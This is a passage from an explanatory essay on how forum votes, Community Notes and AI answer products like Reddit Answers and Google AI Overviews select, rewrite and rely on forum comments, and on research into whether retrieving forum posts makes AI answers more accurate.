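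The accepted mark also attracts votes. *The Influence of Code Comments on the Perceived Helpfulness of Stack Overflow* (2025) cites a study in which people voted for an answer after the asker had accepted it, over others that had scored as high or higher. Stack Overflow used to show the accepted answer first regardless of its score, but now ranks it by votes like any other answer.

Voters can also overlook good posts. Eric Gilbert found in 2013 that Reddit users had missed about half of the site's most popular links the first time someone submitted them. The links became popular only after another user reposted them, so their content can't explain why they failed the first time. A correct comment rarely gets a second chance, because nobody reposts it.

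Votes still carry some information. In a music experiment by Matthew Salganik and Duncan Watts, separate groups of listeners could see what others in their own group had downloaded. Haldar's *The difference between a herd and a crowd* reports that the best songs never did very badly and the worst never did extremely well, but almost any result was possible for the rest. *Discussion quality diffuses in the digital public square* (2017) describes a randomised test on large public Facebook pages, in which readers saw better comments when the page sorted them by other people's reactions instead of newest first. Neither experiment measured truthfulness, but both suggest that votes are better at removing the worst material than at choosing between two reasonable answers.

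### Votes and correctness on Stack Overflow

The most direct comparison of votes with an expert standard is *How Reliable is the Crowdsourced Knowledge of Security Implementation?* (Fischer, Wang and colleagues, 2019). The researchers read the code in 1,429 Stack Overflow answers about Java security and used a list of known mistakes to label each answer secure or insecure. They labelled 644 (45%) insecure.

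| | Secure answers | Insecure answers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Number | 785 | 644 |
| Average score | 5 | 14 |
| Accepted by the asker | 38% | 37% |

An answer's score seems to have carried no information about security in this sample. Insecure answers had a higher average score, but a few very popular answers raised that average, and a test that compares the answers by rank found no difference (p = 0.97). Accepted answers were insecure as often as answers overall (45%). Even among answers from users with at least 20,000 reputation points, 34% were insecure.

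Encrypted web connections were the worst topic, with 355 of 505 answers insecure. A typical question came from a programmer whose app couldn't connect because it couldn't verify the server's certificate. A popular answer was to make the app accept every certificate. This removes the error, so the asker accepts the answer and others with the same error upvote it, but the app will now also trust an attacker's server. Voters were probably judging only whether the code worked.

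Some of the insecure answers are old and recommended methods that researchers broke only later, but they kept the votes they already had. The 45% figure comes from code that appeared more than once on the site, so it may not be the rate for all security answers.

*Stack Overflow Considered Harmful?* (2017) found that insecure answers with a security warning scored higher than those without one, which is slightly more encouraging. Voters may have rewarded the warning, or popular answers may have attracted more people who could spot the flaw.

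For ordinary programming questions, the accepted mark does somewhat better. Amendola, Rulli and colleagues (2026), in *Gender Disparities in StackOverflow's Community-Based Question Answering*, showed people with IT jobs 184 questions with two answers each, without the votes, names or accepted marks. Their choice matched the asker's accepted answer on 66% of the questions, compared with the 50% expected by chance. The raters often disagreed with each other, so some of the mismatches probably involve two good answers. LLaMA-3-8B, a small language model given only the text, matched the raters on 76% of the 104 questions where it chose the same answer after the researchers shuffled the order. Those questions may have been easier than the rest.

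An answer's score may be a better guide to its correctness than the accepted mark. *The Myopia of Crowds* (2016), a study of Stack Overflow's parent network, Stack Exchange, suggests that voters depend less than askers on shortcuts such as an answer's place on the page. The highest-scoring answer also isn't always the accepted one. *Features that Predict the Acceptability of Java and JavaScript Answers* (2021) found that votes had no influence on which answers askers accepted.

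### Votes on health advice

There is much less evidence for health forums, because the studies that had experts rate the advice didn't compare top comments with lower ones. Cole and colleagues found that Reddit received the most ratings of 1, the best on their five-point quality scale (33, against 12 for Patient and 9 for Mumsnet), but also the most ratings of 5, the worst (7, against 1 and 3). Votes that separated good advice from bad would be especially useful on a site with such a wide range of quality, but the study doesn't show whether Reddit's votes did this.

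There is some reason to doubt that upvotes pick out the correct answers, because people who don't recognise poor advice won't know to vote it down. The lay raters in that study gave a chickenpox thread a much better score than the doctors did.

Votes, like forum answers in general, are most useful when people can test the advice and would notice if it failed, and least useful when the damage is invisible, delayed or done to someone else.

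### Community Notes: agreement between people who usually disagree

Some systems try to get more out of ratings than a simple count. On X, volunteers write short notes that add context to misleading posts, and other volunteers rate each note helpful (1), somewhat helpful (0.5) or not helpful (0). This system, Community Notes, publishes a note only if people who usually disagree both find it helpful. It predicts each rating as a sum:

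predicted rating = μ + i_u + i_n + f_u × f_n

Here, μ is the average tendency to rate notes helpful, and i_u is how generous rater u is compared with that average. The terms f_u and f_n place the rater and the note on a single scale of viewpoints, which the algorithm infers from who agreed with whom in the past. If the rater and the note are on the same side, the product of f_u and f_n is positive, which raises the predicted rating. The term i_n is the note's helpfulness after allowing for generous raters and for people who like notes from their own side. A note generally needs an i_n of at least 0.40.

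Suppose 90 raters from one camp, at +1 on the scale, and 10 from the other, at −1, rate two notes. Each rater would give an average note 0.3. In the larger camp, 81 raters like Note A and 72 like Note B. In the smaller camp, 1 likes A and 8 like B. A simple vote would choose A by 82 to 80. In the model, A's average ratings of 0.9 from the larger camp and 0.1 from the smaller one give it an i_n of 0.2 and a viewpoint of 0.4, because most of its support comes from its own side. B averages 0.8 in both camps, which gives it an i_n of 0.5 and a viewpoint of 0, so only B passes.

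This example leaves out a penalty that lowers i_n when a note has few ratings. Laprevotte (2026) calculates in *Needs More Ratings* that the penalty has the same effect as about nine extra ratings of zero helpfulness. Note B would therefore need about 36 ratings of the same quality to pass. The Wilson formula similarly lowers the score of a comment with few votes.

The algorithm never checks a note against a source, but the published notes seem to be accurate. Medical Xpress (2024) reported that medical experts examined 205 notes about COVID-19 vaccines and judged 97.5% of them entirely accurate and 0.5% inaccurate. One of the researchers said that the notes typically dealt with obvious misinformation, so notes on harder topics may be less accurate. *Threats to the sustainability of Community Notes on X* (2025) points out that notes often rely on professional fact-checkers, so the rating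 method may not be the only reason for their accuracy.

*Fact-check?* (2026) gives a rough test of what the ratings add. It covers 19,042 posts that X users had asked Grok to check. Volunteers wrote critical notes on 25.4% of the posts that Grok judged false and 10.0% of those it judged true. Of the posts with such notes, 27.5% of the false ones and 15.5% of the true ones had a note displayed after rating. False posts were therefore about 2.5 times as likely as true ones to receive a critical note, and about 4.5 times as likely to have one displayed. The ratings may be more accurate than these figures suggest, because Grok makes mistakes and over a third of the notes displayed on "true" posts added context or corrected details without disputing the main claim.

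This caution leaves most notes unpublished. Laprevotte puts the share published at 9%, with an average delay of 26 hours after the post. Of the waiting notes that failed only the 0.40 threshold, about a third would have passed with more ratings like the ones they already had. Posts that were harder to check were also less likely to get a published note (5.0%, against 9.3% for the easiest), according to *The Laziness of the Crowd* (2026). An assistant therefore can't treat the absence of a note as a sign that a post is true.

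A published note may also disappear. Chuai, Lenzini and Pröllochs (2026) found in *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* that 30.2% of displayed notes later lost their helpful status. Once a note became public, people who usually disagreed with its author gave it more negative ratings, so a note's disappearance doesn't prove that it was wrong.

Raters may also have become less independent. Since September 2022, volunteers have needed a record of ratings that match notes' final outcomes before they can write notes themselves. Alimohammadi, Huang and colleagues (2026) found in *Auditing the Auditors* that the minority camp's share of raters then fell from 41.6% to 36.2%, and that its remaining members moved towards the centre. They see this as evidence that people began to rate strategically. But Elon Musk bought Twitter in October 2022, so other changes may have contributed. If people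 rate a note by guessing what others will say, agreement between the camps is weaker evidence that the note is correct.

### The "surprisingly popular" answer

In 2017, Dražen Prelec, Sebastian Seung and John McCoy proposed another method, for questions on which the majority is wrong. People give their own answer and predict how others will answer. The method selects the answer that is more common than people predicted.

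Suppose 100 Bosch owners say what E15 means. Sixty-five say a dead pump and 35 say a leak, so a majority vote picks the pump. The owners who say pump think the answer is obvious and predict, on average, that 85% will agree with them. The owners who say leak know that blaming the pump is a common mistake and predict that 70% will do so. The average prediction across all 100 owners is about 80% for the pump and 20% for the leak. The leak got 35% of the votes, well above the predicted 20%, so the method picks the leak, which is correct.

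The method works because people who know the right answer often also know the popular wrong one, while those who are wrong may never have heard of the right one. In tests on subjects such as US state capitals and skin diagnoses, it made about a fifth fewer errors than majority voting. But it can fail because people with a fringe belief often know they are in the minority, which can make their answer surprisingly popular too.

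Forums don't collect predictions, so an assistant can't apply the method to a thread. The closest substitute is a comment such as "everyone will tell you it's the pump, but check the base for water first". Its author knows the popular answer and has a reason for rejecting it. Cranks also write this way, so the reason still needs checking.

### What an assistant can infer from a high score

A high score means that many people saw a comment and more of them liked it than disliked it, but it doesn't show what share of the votes were upvotes. Reddit stopped showing separate upvote and downvote totals in 2014, so a score of 20 could mean 20 upvotes and no downvotes, or 520 upvotes and 500 downvotes. An assistant that sees only the score can't calculate the Wilson bound, which requires both totals.

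Scores are mainly comparable between replies posted in the same thread at about the same time. If the pump diagnosis was posted within ten minutes and has 400 points, while the leak diagnosis was posted the next day and has 12, much of the gap may come from how many people saw each one. The assistant should treat the second reply as little read rather than rejected. Follow-up replies that report what happened when someone tried the fix are better evidence than either score.

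For a question like how to rotate a photo on a phone, a high score is a fair reason to try that answer first, provided the votes are genuine and recent enough to apply to the current software. For a question about a drug dose or the security of a login page, a high score suggests only that the advice is popular, and the assistant needs a medical reference or the software's documentation to check whether it is right.

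## Which comments does an assistant select, and how does it change them?

A high score strongly predicts that Reddit Answers, Reddit's own AI search, will use a comment, though it is weak evidence that the comment is correct. Goyal and colleagues found the link between score and selection by comparing the comments Reddit Answers used with others in the same threads, which was possible because it lists its sources. They didn't grade the answers as true or false, so anything their figures suggest about accuracy is an inference.

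### Ten thousand questions, asked three times

The researchers started with a year of posts from 20 communities where people ask for advice on subjects such as money, health, law and relationships. Ten were large, with a median of 3.5 million subscribers, and ten were small, with a median of 210,000. Reddit Answers refused about three quarters of the posts when they were pasted in whole, so the researchers had a language model condense each post into a short question, such as "What is the D: drive on my computer?" They put all 10,000 questions to Reddit Answers three times, about five hours apart, and downloaded every thread the answers drew on. These threads contained 14.68 million comments.

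Two answers to the same question often drew on different threads. The threads were identical in 41.8% of pairs for questions from the large communities and 24.6% for questions from the small ones. When the threads weren't identical, they usually differed a lot. In the large communities, the median such pair shared only 26% of its threads.

Nearly all of the variation came from retrieval. Two answers to a question from a large community had almost identical text 89.6% of the time when they used the same threads, but in only one of 8,657 pairs when the threads differed. Someone who asks about E15 twice could therefore get the leak from one set of threads and the pump from another. The answers averaged about 0.9 on a scale of similarity in meaning where 1 is identical, but that measure mostly reflects the topic, so two answers about E15 could score high while recommending different repairs.

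A typical answer combined posts from about seven communities, and only about one post in six came from the community where the question originated. For questions from small communities, roughly two thirds of the posts came from larger ones. This could cause errors when the right answer depends on where the person lives. One question, about children's savings accounts, came from a New Zealand finance forum, and a New Zealander couldn't open the accounts recommended in a thread from a large American forum. This problem may be smaller in real use than in the audit, because the condensed questions usually left out the person's nationality, which a real user might have typed.

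Reddit Answers found the post a question was based on for 35.7% of questions from large communities and 42.6% of those from small ones, and it was more likely to find posts with high scores. For 79.3% of the questions tested, none of the posts it retrieved was closer in meaning to the question than the original post. The researchers conclude that a search for better matches doesn't explain why the product retrieves posts from so many parts of Reddit. But this comparison favours the original post, because the question is a rewritten version of it.

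### What gets a comment selected

The researchers report their selection results as odds ratios. The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, and an odds ratio is the number by which a given difference multiplies those odds. If a comment has a 10% chance of selection, its odds are 1 to 9, and an odds ratio of 2.88 raises its chance to about 24%.

That is the odds ratio for a comment whose score ranks one standard deviation higher within its thread. If ranks are evenly spread, one standard deviation is about 29 percentile points, or the distance from the middle of the thread to roughly the top fifth. The table gives the main odds ratios. Each controls for the other features of the comment's position and format, except in the two rows on wording, which control only for length.

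| Feature of the comment | Odds ratio for selection |
| --- | --- |
| Higher score rank in the thread (one standard deviation) | 2.88 |
| Contains a link to another site | 2.25 |
| Replies directly to the post | 1.97 |
| Longer (one standard deviation) | 1.79 |
| More formal wording (one standard deviation) | 1.49 |
| More wording of personal experience (one standard deviation) | 0.79 |
| Posted later (one standard deviation) | 0.73 |
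| Deeper in a chain of replies (one standard deviation) | 0.50 |
| Pinned to the top of the thread | 0.05 |
| Marked as official by a moderator | 0.01 |

The median selected comment scored higher than 91% of the comments in its thread, compared with 45% for the median unselected comment. Comments with a score of zero or below made up 5.1% of all comments but only 0.53% of those selected. Selected comments also appeared earlier, a median of 1.2 hours after the post compared with 5.9 hours for the rest, so the advantage that early comments have in voting carries over into the answers.

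Among selected comments, 92% replied directly to the post, compared with 53% of all comments. This can hurt accuracy because corrections and reports from people who tried a fix usually appear as replies to other comments. If the dishwasher's owner replies "no, the pump was fine, it was a leak" to the top suggestion, Reddit Answers is likely to pick up the suggestion and miss the correction. Comments by the person who wrote the post had an odds ratio of 0.55 for being selected. There was no clear penalty among direct replies, so the low figure probably reflects where these people comment rather than who they are, but their reports are still selected less often.

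Reddit Answers almost never used comments that a moderator had marked as official. Many of these are reminders of a forum's rules, which would be useless in an answer. But a moderator may also use one to warn that the top comment is dangerous, and the answer would probably omit that warning too. The audit didn't test whether a verified expert's badge makes a comment more likely to be used.

Reddit Answers selected formal comments more often than comments about personal experience, partly because voters also favour formal ones. Score and position accounted for 37% of the disadvantage of personal comments. Among comments of similar visibility, personal ones were still less likely to be selected, with an odds ratio of 0.86. Reddit Answers therefore seems to favour text that already reads like an answer, beyond the effect of visibility.

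These results do not prove that a high score causes selection. A comment that answers the question directly is likely both to attract votes and to be selected, and the researchers did not measure how directly each comment answered. As a partial check, they repeated the analysis using only direct replies to the post. The odds ratio for score barely changed, at 2.86, but the odds ratio for links fell to 1.59. Adding votes to a poor comment might still raise its chance of selection by much less than these figures suggest.

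Assistants that search the whole web also choose between forum comments and other kinds of pages. *Answer Bubbles* (2026), which shares two authors with the Reddit Answers audit, compared how systems including ChatGPT's underlying model, Perplexity and Google AI Overviews responded to 11,000 real searches. The AI summaries drew disproportionately on Wikipedia and on longer sources, and made less use of the social media pages they cited. An answer may therefore cite a Reddit thread but use little of its content.

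### From "this worked for me" to general advice

Reddit Answers rewrites the selected comments as a single text. For 1,000 of the questions, Goyal and colleagues compared the wording of its answers with that of the comments it quoted. They also asked two OpenAI models the same questions and required them to search the web. These models cited almost no Reddit pages, so their columns show how AI answers generally read rather than how the models rewrite comments.

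| Type of word | Share of words in the comments | Reddit Answers | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First person singular ("I", "my") | 3.3% | −98% | −92% | −72% |
| Past tense | 2.7% | −68% | −72% | −65% |
| Hedging ("maybe", "perhaps") | 4.0% | +17% | −21% | +2% |
| Certainty ("always", "definitely") | 1.5% | −14% | −36% | −41% |
| Swearing | 0.1% | −95% | −99% | −90% |

The use of "I" and "my" fell most, by 98%, in Reddit Answers, the product built entirely from people's own accounts of their experiences. Reddit Answers quotes some comments and links to them, so readers still see a little of the original testimony. Because the fall is so steep, the figure probably describes mainly the text around those quotations.

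Suppose a commenter writes, "I tipped mine back to drain the base, and the code went away." An assistant might rewrite this as "Tipping the dishwasher back drains the base and clears E15", and then turn it into a numbered step. The comment was probably true of one machine on one occasion, but the answer applies it to every machine. That is false for machines that are still leaking, because the base fills again and the code returns. The owner also can't tell from the answer whether one person or fifty reported success.

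Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, measured the same kinds of change in 4,900 summaries that ten models wrote of scientific texts. They counted a summary as broader than its source if it dropped a quantity such as "75% of patients", changed a finding from the past tense to the present, or turned a finding into a recommendation. Depending on the model and instructions, 26 to 73% of the summaries by DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and LLaMA 3.3 70B were broader than their sources. Claude models' summaries didn't differ significantly from the originals in breadth.

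Telling the models to avoid inaccuracies nearly doubled the odds of a broad conclusion, compared with a plain request to summarise. The researchers didn't check whether the broader claims were true, and some may have been. The models are also old, and a scientific abstract is much more carefully worded than a Reddit comment. Still, the results suggest that some models tend to turn a particular case into a general rule, and that this isn't unique to Reddit Answers.

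Reddit Answers used more cautious language than the comments did. Hedging words rose from 4.0% of the text in the comments to 4.7% in the answers, and words expressing certainty became slightly less common.

Both findings can be true because people often show the limits of what they know without hedging. Someone who writes "I tipped mine back and the code went away" is sure of what happened and has no need for a "maybe", but readers can see that the comment concerns one dishwasher. "Tipping the machine back may help" is hedged but gives readers less information about the evidence, because "may" could mean one success or fifty successes and ten failures. Counting cautious words also can't show whether the caution is in the right place, since an answer could hedge about a harmless cleaning tip and state the wrong diagnosis flatly.

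The extra hedging in Reddit Answers may not be typical of other assistants. GPT-4o-mini used 21% fewer hedging words than the Reddit comments, while GPT-5's difference was within the margin of error. *Answer Bubbles* found that adding search reduced hedging by up to 60% but left confident language in place. These figures have different baselines, because *Answer Bubbles* measured how search changed AI answers, while the audit compared answers with the comments behind them.

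Reddit has since extended this kind of rewriting to shopping. *Reddit Reviews want to turn user discussions into easily digestible product reviews* (Oberoi, 2026) describes a feature that launched in the US in November and covers about 10,000 products. It gives an AI-written summary and an overview of users' opinions, with links to the original discussions. Those links will matter because a claim such as "the pump fails after two years" could be based on reports from only a few owners or from hundreds.

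### Claims that the comments may not support

An answer can also include claims that appear in none of its comments. Goyal and colleagues split a sample of answers into 2,000 individual claims and looked for support for each one in the comments the answer quoted, those it listed without quoting, and the eight most similar comments from the rest of the retrieved threads. Two AI systems judged the claims separately and disagreed widely.

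| Result | Share of claims |
| --- | --- |
| Unsupported according to MiniCheck, a model built for this task | 28.8% |
| Unsupported according to GPT-4o-mini | 11.0% |
| Unsupported according to both | 8.7% |
| Unsupported according to at least one | 31.1% |

MiniCheck's figure is probably too high. MiniCheck scored 77.4% on a standard test that averages its accuracy on supported and unsupported claims. If it were equally accurate on both, it would flag almost 23% of claims even if all were supported. Correcting for that gives a rate of unsupported claims of about 11%, the same as GPT-4o-mini's. The match may be a coincidence, since MiniCheck's accuracy could be different on forum text.

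The true rate of unsupported claims could even be below 8.7%, because both systems could misread the same paraphrase. The researchers trust the ranking of subjects more than the rates. Both systems found the highest rate of unsupported claims in answers about finance, at 37.5% for MiniCheck and 13.5% for GPT-4o-mini. An unsupported claim may still be true, but the reader can't check it against the comments.

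### Glue on pizza

In May 2024, Google's AI Overviews advised people whose cheese slid off their pizza to add "about 1/8 cup of non-toxic glue" to the sauce. The technology news site 404 Media, in *Google Is Paying Reddit $60 Million for Fucksmith*, traced the advice to a comment that a Reddit user called Fucksmith had posted 11 years earlier. The glue answer was real, though many other screenshots of absurd AI Overviews from that month were fake. Google's own account of the episode, *AI Overviews*, gives the glue as an example of "sarcastic or troll-y content" from forums.

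The answer kept the comment's wording almost intact, so the rewriting did little damage here. The joke already looked like advice because it gave a quantity, a method and a reason. A person reading the thread would have seen the username and realised the idea was silly, and might have found replies playing along. The answer removed the username and the surrounding thread and presented the sentence as a cooking tip. The Reddit Answers audit didn't measure humour, but the near disappearance of swearing suggests that an answer can lose many signs of tone.

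Google describes a similar problem with the question "How many rocks should I eat?" Hardly anyone had written seriously about this, and one of the few pages on the topic was satire that a geology software company had republished on its website. The satire was therefore already out of its original context when Google's system found it.

Google said it had made more than a dozen technical changes. It limited the use of satire and humour, restricted user-generated content in answers that could give misleading advice, and stopped showing AI Overviews for some kinds of question. It didn't publish error rates from before and after, so the effect of these changes is hard to judge. Google said that fewer than one in 7 million queries with an AI Overview had led to a violation of its content policies, but that figure covers harmful or obscene material, and a false answer can comply with the policies.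 AI Overviews were still citing Reddit in 2025.

### Heroin for pain

In October 2025, 404 Media reported in *Reddit's AI Suggests Users Try Heroin* that Reddit Answers had given dangerous advice on pain. A healthcare worker had noticed links to AI answers under a thread in r/familymedicine, a forum for doctors. One answer, on managing pain without opioids, suggested kratom, a plant extract that US regulators warn can cause liver damage, seizures and addiction. According to the worker, quoted in Slashdot's *Reddit Mod Warns 'Do Not Trust' AI-Powered 'Reddit Answers'* (2025), the first post cited in that answer urged people to stop their prescribed medication and take high doses of kratom.

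The heroin answer came when the worker asked whether the drug had medical uses. Its wording, quoted in Futurism's *Reddit's AI Suggests That People Suffering Chronic Pain Try Opioids*, was milder than the headlines. It described heroin as "sometimes used in pain management", called this controversial, and reported that one Reddit user credited heroin with saving their life, though it "also led to addiction". The worker said that another answer to the question warned about addiction and linked to crisis services.

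The answer therefore didn't tell anyone to take heroin, but it was still bad. It didn't explain that doctors in Britain prescribe heroin for severe pain, under the name diamorphine, while in the US it has no accepted medical use. It also offered a single user's story as evidence on a medical question. Careful rewriting wouldn't have solved this problem, since the story kept its attribution and a quotation, unlike most testimony in the audit. The question called for a medical source, but Reddit Answers searches only Reddit.

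The kratom case is more worrying in one respect, because nobody had asked about kratom. Reddit placed the link under a discussion among doctors, where patients could easily mistake the answer for the forum's own advice. The moderators couldn't turn the feature off, so they urged users in a pinned notice to disregard all of its answers.

Reddit responded by removing links to AI answers on sensitive topics from the pages of individual posts. It announced no other change, and an employee likewise told moderators that the company had changed "where Answers appears". Neither Reddit's statement nor the employee's mentions a change in how the product selects comments or writes about health, although Futurism describes the update as a patch that stops the system from discussing controversial topics. In the 2026 audit, Reddit Answers refused only about 1% of the 10,000 questions, although one in twenty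 came from the medical forum r/AskDocs.

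## Does retrieving forum content make answers more accurate?

Retrieving forum content made answers less accurate in the most direct test, which used political claims, but more accurate in several tests on programming. A simple model shows how both can happen.

### When a second opinion helps

This model is an illustration, with made-up numbers. An assistant faces a yes-or-no question. Its closed-book answer is right with probability p, the forum's answer is right with probability q, and their mistakes are independent. The forum can change the outcome only when the two disagree. The forum alone is right with probability q(1 − p), and the assistant alone is right with probability p(1 − q). If the assistant adopts the forum's answer in a fraction f of disagreements, then:

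change in accuracy = f[q(1 − p) − p(1 − q)] = f(q − p)

An assistant that switches to the forum's answer regardless of which answer is right becomes more accurate only if the forum is more accurate than the assistant. If the assistant is right 90% of the time, the forum is right 80% of the time, and the assistant switches in half of their disagreements, its accuracy changes by 0.5 × (0.8 − 0.9), a loss of 5 percentage points, even though the forum is usually right.

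The result is different if the assistant can partly tell right corrections from wrong ones. The last column of the table shows what happens if it adopts 80% of the forum's right corrections and 10% of its wrong ones.

| Type of disagreement | Share of questions | Effect if it switches half the time | Effect if it switches selectively |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Only the forum is right | 8% | +4.0 points | +6.4 points |
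| Only the assistant is right | 18% | −9.0 points | −1.8 points |
| Net change | | −5.0 points | +4.6 points |

To break even here, the assistant has to adopt right corrections 2.25 times as readily as wrong ones. If its closed-book accuracy were 97%, it would have to adopt them about eight times as readily. A more accurate model therefore has to be better at telling right corrections from wrong ones to gain anything from the same forum, and that depends on how it weighs sources against each other.

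Assuming independent errors probably overstates the benefit of retrieval, because models learn from forum posts and may have picked up the same mistakes. If the forum were wrong on every question that the assistant gets wrong, retrieval could not correct any of those answers, and the selective assistant would lose 1 point instead of gaining 4.6.

A single accuracy figure doesn't show how many answers retrieval corrected and how many it made wrong. *RAG-Stress* (2026) measures how often models abandon an answer they got right without retrieval for a wrong one that the retrieved text supports, and recommends reporting that rate separately for this reason. Most of the studies below report only the net change in accuracy.

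### Political claims and Reddit posts

In *Worse than Zero-shot?*, Zeng, Gupta and colleagues (2025) built a test called RAGuard from 2,648 claims by US presidential candidates between 2000 and 2024. The fact-checking organisation PolitiFact had already judged each claim. The researchers left out the half-true ones and sorted the rest into true and false groups of almost equal size, so guessing would score about 50%.

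For each claim, GPT-4 wrote a few search keywords, and the researchers collected the top ten Reddit posts that Google returned. This gave them 16,331 posts, averaging 161 words. GPT-4 then decided, based on each post, whether it agreed with the claim. The researchers labelled a post supporting if GPT-4's decision matched PolitiFact's verdict (16.4% of posts) and misleading if it was the opposite (11.1%). The remaining 72.5% were labelled unrelated, meaning that they were on the topic but didn't help to settle the claim.

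Eight models then judged the claims without any posts (closed-book), with the one or five posts closest in meaning to the claim, with posts from the Google search for that claim, and with only misleading posts. The prompt included a warning that the posts might be irrelevant or wrong. The table gives the percentage of claims that each model judged correctly.

| Model | Closed-book | One retrieved post | Five retrieved posts | Posts from the claim's own search | Misleading posts only |
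| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OLMo-1B | 56.9 | 52.7 | 49.7 | 53.9 | 44.0 |
| Llama 3 8B | 62.5 | 59.4 | 61.4 | 61.1 | 36.8 |
| Mistral 7B | 64.0 | 59.1 | 58.9 | 51.6 | 26.9 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 61.1 | 56.7 | 57.6 | 52.4 | 30.6 |
| GPT-4o | 67.3 | 64.8 | 65.9 | 53.2 | 46.0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 74.5 | 70.1 | 68.6 | 52.6 | 36.0 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 70.0 | 66.9 | 57.8 | 50.1 | 38.3 |
| o4-mini | 63.7 | 62.8 | 63.1 | 51.9 | 33.4 |

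All eight models scored lower with Reddit posts than without them, in every condition. One retrieved post lowered scores by 3.4 points on average, and five lowered them by 4.6. The paper gives no error bars, but with 2,648 claims, chance could move a score by almost two points. The drops for o4-mini may therefore be noise, though chance is a poor explanation for why all eight models did worse.

The simple model explains some of this. Of the posts that took a side, 60% supported the right verdict. If q is about 0.6, any assistant model with a closed-book accuracy above 60% should lose accuracy by switching indiscriminately, and seven of the eight were above 60%. However, OLMo-1B, at 57%, should have gained slightly but lost 4 points.

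One reason may be that unrelated posts also lower accuracy, which the simple model leaves out. Zeng and colleagues report that such posts cut Llama 3's accuracy from 61.1% to 50.2%. Some of that drop may come from the scoring, which counted any reply other than "true" or "false" as wrong, so a model would have been marked wrong for saying the post didn't address the claim.

The models often made crude mistakes. One model treated a user's question complaining about a tax bill as evidence that taxes had gone up. Another used a post about a cost of $300 million to support a claim about $300 billion. Retrieving more posts increased the share of claims with at least one misleading post, from 21.3% with one retrieved post to 44.8% with five.

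The researchers also tried a method designed to handle poor retrieval by scoring the retrieved documents and searching the web when they look weak. Llama 2 scored 50.6% without retrieval and 37.2% with this method. The method searched the web in 70% of cases but mostly found general pages, such as Wikipedia articles, that did little to settle specific political claims.

### How people did with the same posts

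Four people judged 64 of the claims, first from memory and then with one post per claim. Two were PhD-level experts in neighbouring fields, and two knew only the basics of politics. The posts helped the two non-experts, while the experts' accuracy was high from the start and changed little. The researchers see this as a significant gap between human and machine reasoning.

The comparison has two weaknesses besides its small size. People made their second judgement after committing to a first, so they could keep it, whereas the models started afresh each time and never saw their closed-book answer. The sample also had 36 supporting posts, 20 misleading ones and only 8 unrelated ones, although unrelated posts make up most of the full collection. However, the models' scores on these 64 claims were within 5% of their scores on the whole set.

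### How far the RAGuard result extends

The "misleading posts only" column is partly circular, because the researchers chose those posts for having led GPT-4 to the wrong verdict. It shows what happens when retrieval goes as badly as possible, but gives little indication of how often that happens. The posts don't seem to be misleading only to GPT-4, though. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Flash mostly gave the same labels when they repeated the labelling on a sample (agreement of 0.79 and 0.65, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance). GPT-4o, the tested model most closely related to GPT-4, also had the highest score in that column.

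The results for one and five retrieved posts avoid this problem. The models received whatever the search returned, regardless of label, so the finding that retrieval hurt doesn't depend on GPT-4's judgement.

A more serious limit is that RAGuard's documents appear to be opening posts without the replies. The instructions for the human judges describe each document as a post's title and main text, and many documents begin with a question. Forum answers are mostly in the comments, so RAGuard tests how an assistant responds to what Reddit users assert and ask rather than to their replies. Full threads might make the assistant's answers more accurate, because someone may have corrected the post, or less accurate, because they could contain more misleading claims.

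Forum users also have trouble judging political claims, because they can't test them as they would advice on repairing a dishwasher, and many are partisan. More than a third of the claims (1,008) came from Donald Trump. The models may also have seen PolitiFact's verdicts on older claims during training, which would raise their closed-book scores and leave less room for retrieval to improve them.

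All eight models are old by late-2026 standards, and apparently no one has published a rerun on newer ones. The nearest evidence is indirect and concerns only closed-book ability. In *Community-based fact-checking does not detectably reduce subsequent misleading posting by corrected users* (2026), GPT-5.4 rated how misleading 2,159 PolitiFact claims were. At the study's chosen cutoff, it recognised 90.8% of the false or mostly false claims and 65.7% of the true or mostly true ones. These average 78%, compared with 67% for GPT-4o in RAGuard.

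This is only a rough sign that p has risen, because the two sets of claims differ and the researchers set the cutoff using the same data. If p has risen and Reddit posts are no more accurate than before, using them indiscriminately could lower newer models' accuracy more than it lowered older models'. But newer models may also be better at ignoring bad posts, and only a rerun could show which effect is larger.

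### The same kind of claim with better sources

RAGuard doesn't show that retrieval in general is bad for political fact-checking. In *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking*, DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2025) tested 15 models, some with ordinary web search, on more than 6,000 PolitiFact claims. The models chose among PolitiFact's six verdicts, from "True" to "Pants on Fire". The researchers scored them from 0 to 1 using macro F1, which gives each verdict equal weight. Without search, standard models scored only about 0.1 to 0.3.

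Search raised GPT-4o's score by 0.50 and GPT-4o mini's by 0.35. Much of the gain probably came from finding an existing answer, since with search on, GPT-4o linked to PolitiFact's article on the claim in 46% of its replies. Gemini models did worse with search on, but they produced almost no links, so the search may rarely have found anything useful. When the researchers supplied summaries of PolitiFact's articles, including the verdicts, GPT-4o scored 0.90 without web search.

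GPT-4o lost a point or two with Reddit posts and gained a lot with the open web. The two studies used different scores and versions of the task, so we can compare the directions of these changes but not their sizes. When professionals have already checked a claim, accuracy depends mainly on whether the search finds their work. Forum posts that displace that work from the results reduce accuracy, even if the posts themselves are harmless.

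### Programming questions

Programming gives a better test of whether forum content can help, because researchers can check answers by running the code. *CodeRAG-Bench* (2024) gave GPT-4o several kinds of retrieved text on two sets of Python problems. HumanEval asks for short, self-contained functions, while ODEX asks for code that uses various software libraries. The table shows the percentage of problems for which the model's first attempt passed the tests.

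| Retrieved text | HumanEval | ODEX |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 75.6 | 44.6 |
| Stack Overflow posts | 91.5 | 40.3 |
| Library documentation | 90.9 | 47.6 |
| Tutorials | 90.2 | 44.2 |
| Code from GitHub | 84.8 | 39.4 |
| Solutions to programming problems | 94.5 | 49.2 |

Retrieving Stack Overflow posts raised GPT-4o's score on HumanEval by 16 points. The researchers found that many of the retrieved posts were about the same problem as the test question and could have revealed the answer. The gain is therefore a poor measure of how well the model reasons from a post. This overlap is less of a problem for judging real use, since people often ask questions that someone on Stack Overflow answered years ago.

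On ODEX, the same source lowered GPT-4o's score by 4 points, while official documentation raised it by 3. One possible reason, which the study didn't test, is that library code depends on the library's version, and old posts often use an old version. The pattern was similar for StarCoder2, a much smaller model, which gained at most 4 points on HumanEval and lost 3 to 4 on ODEX.

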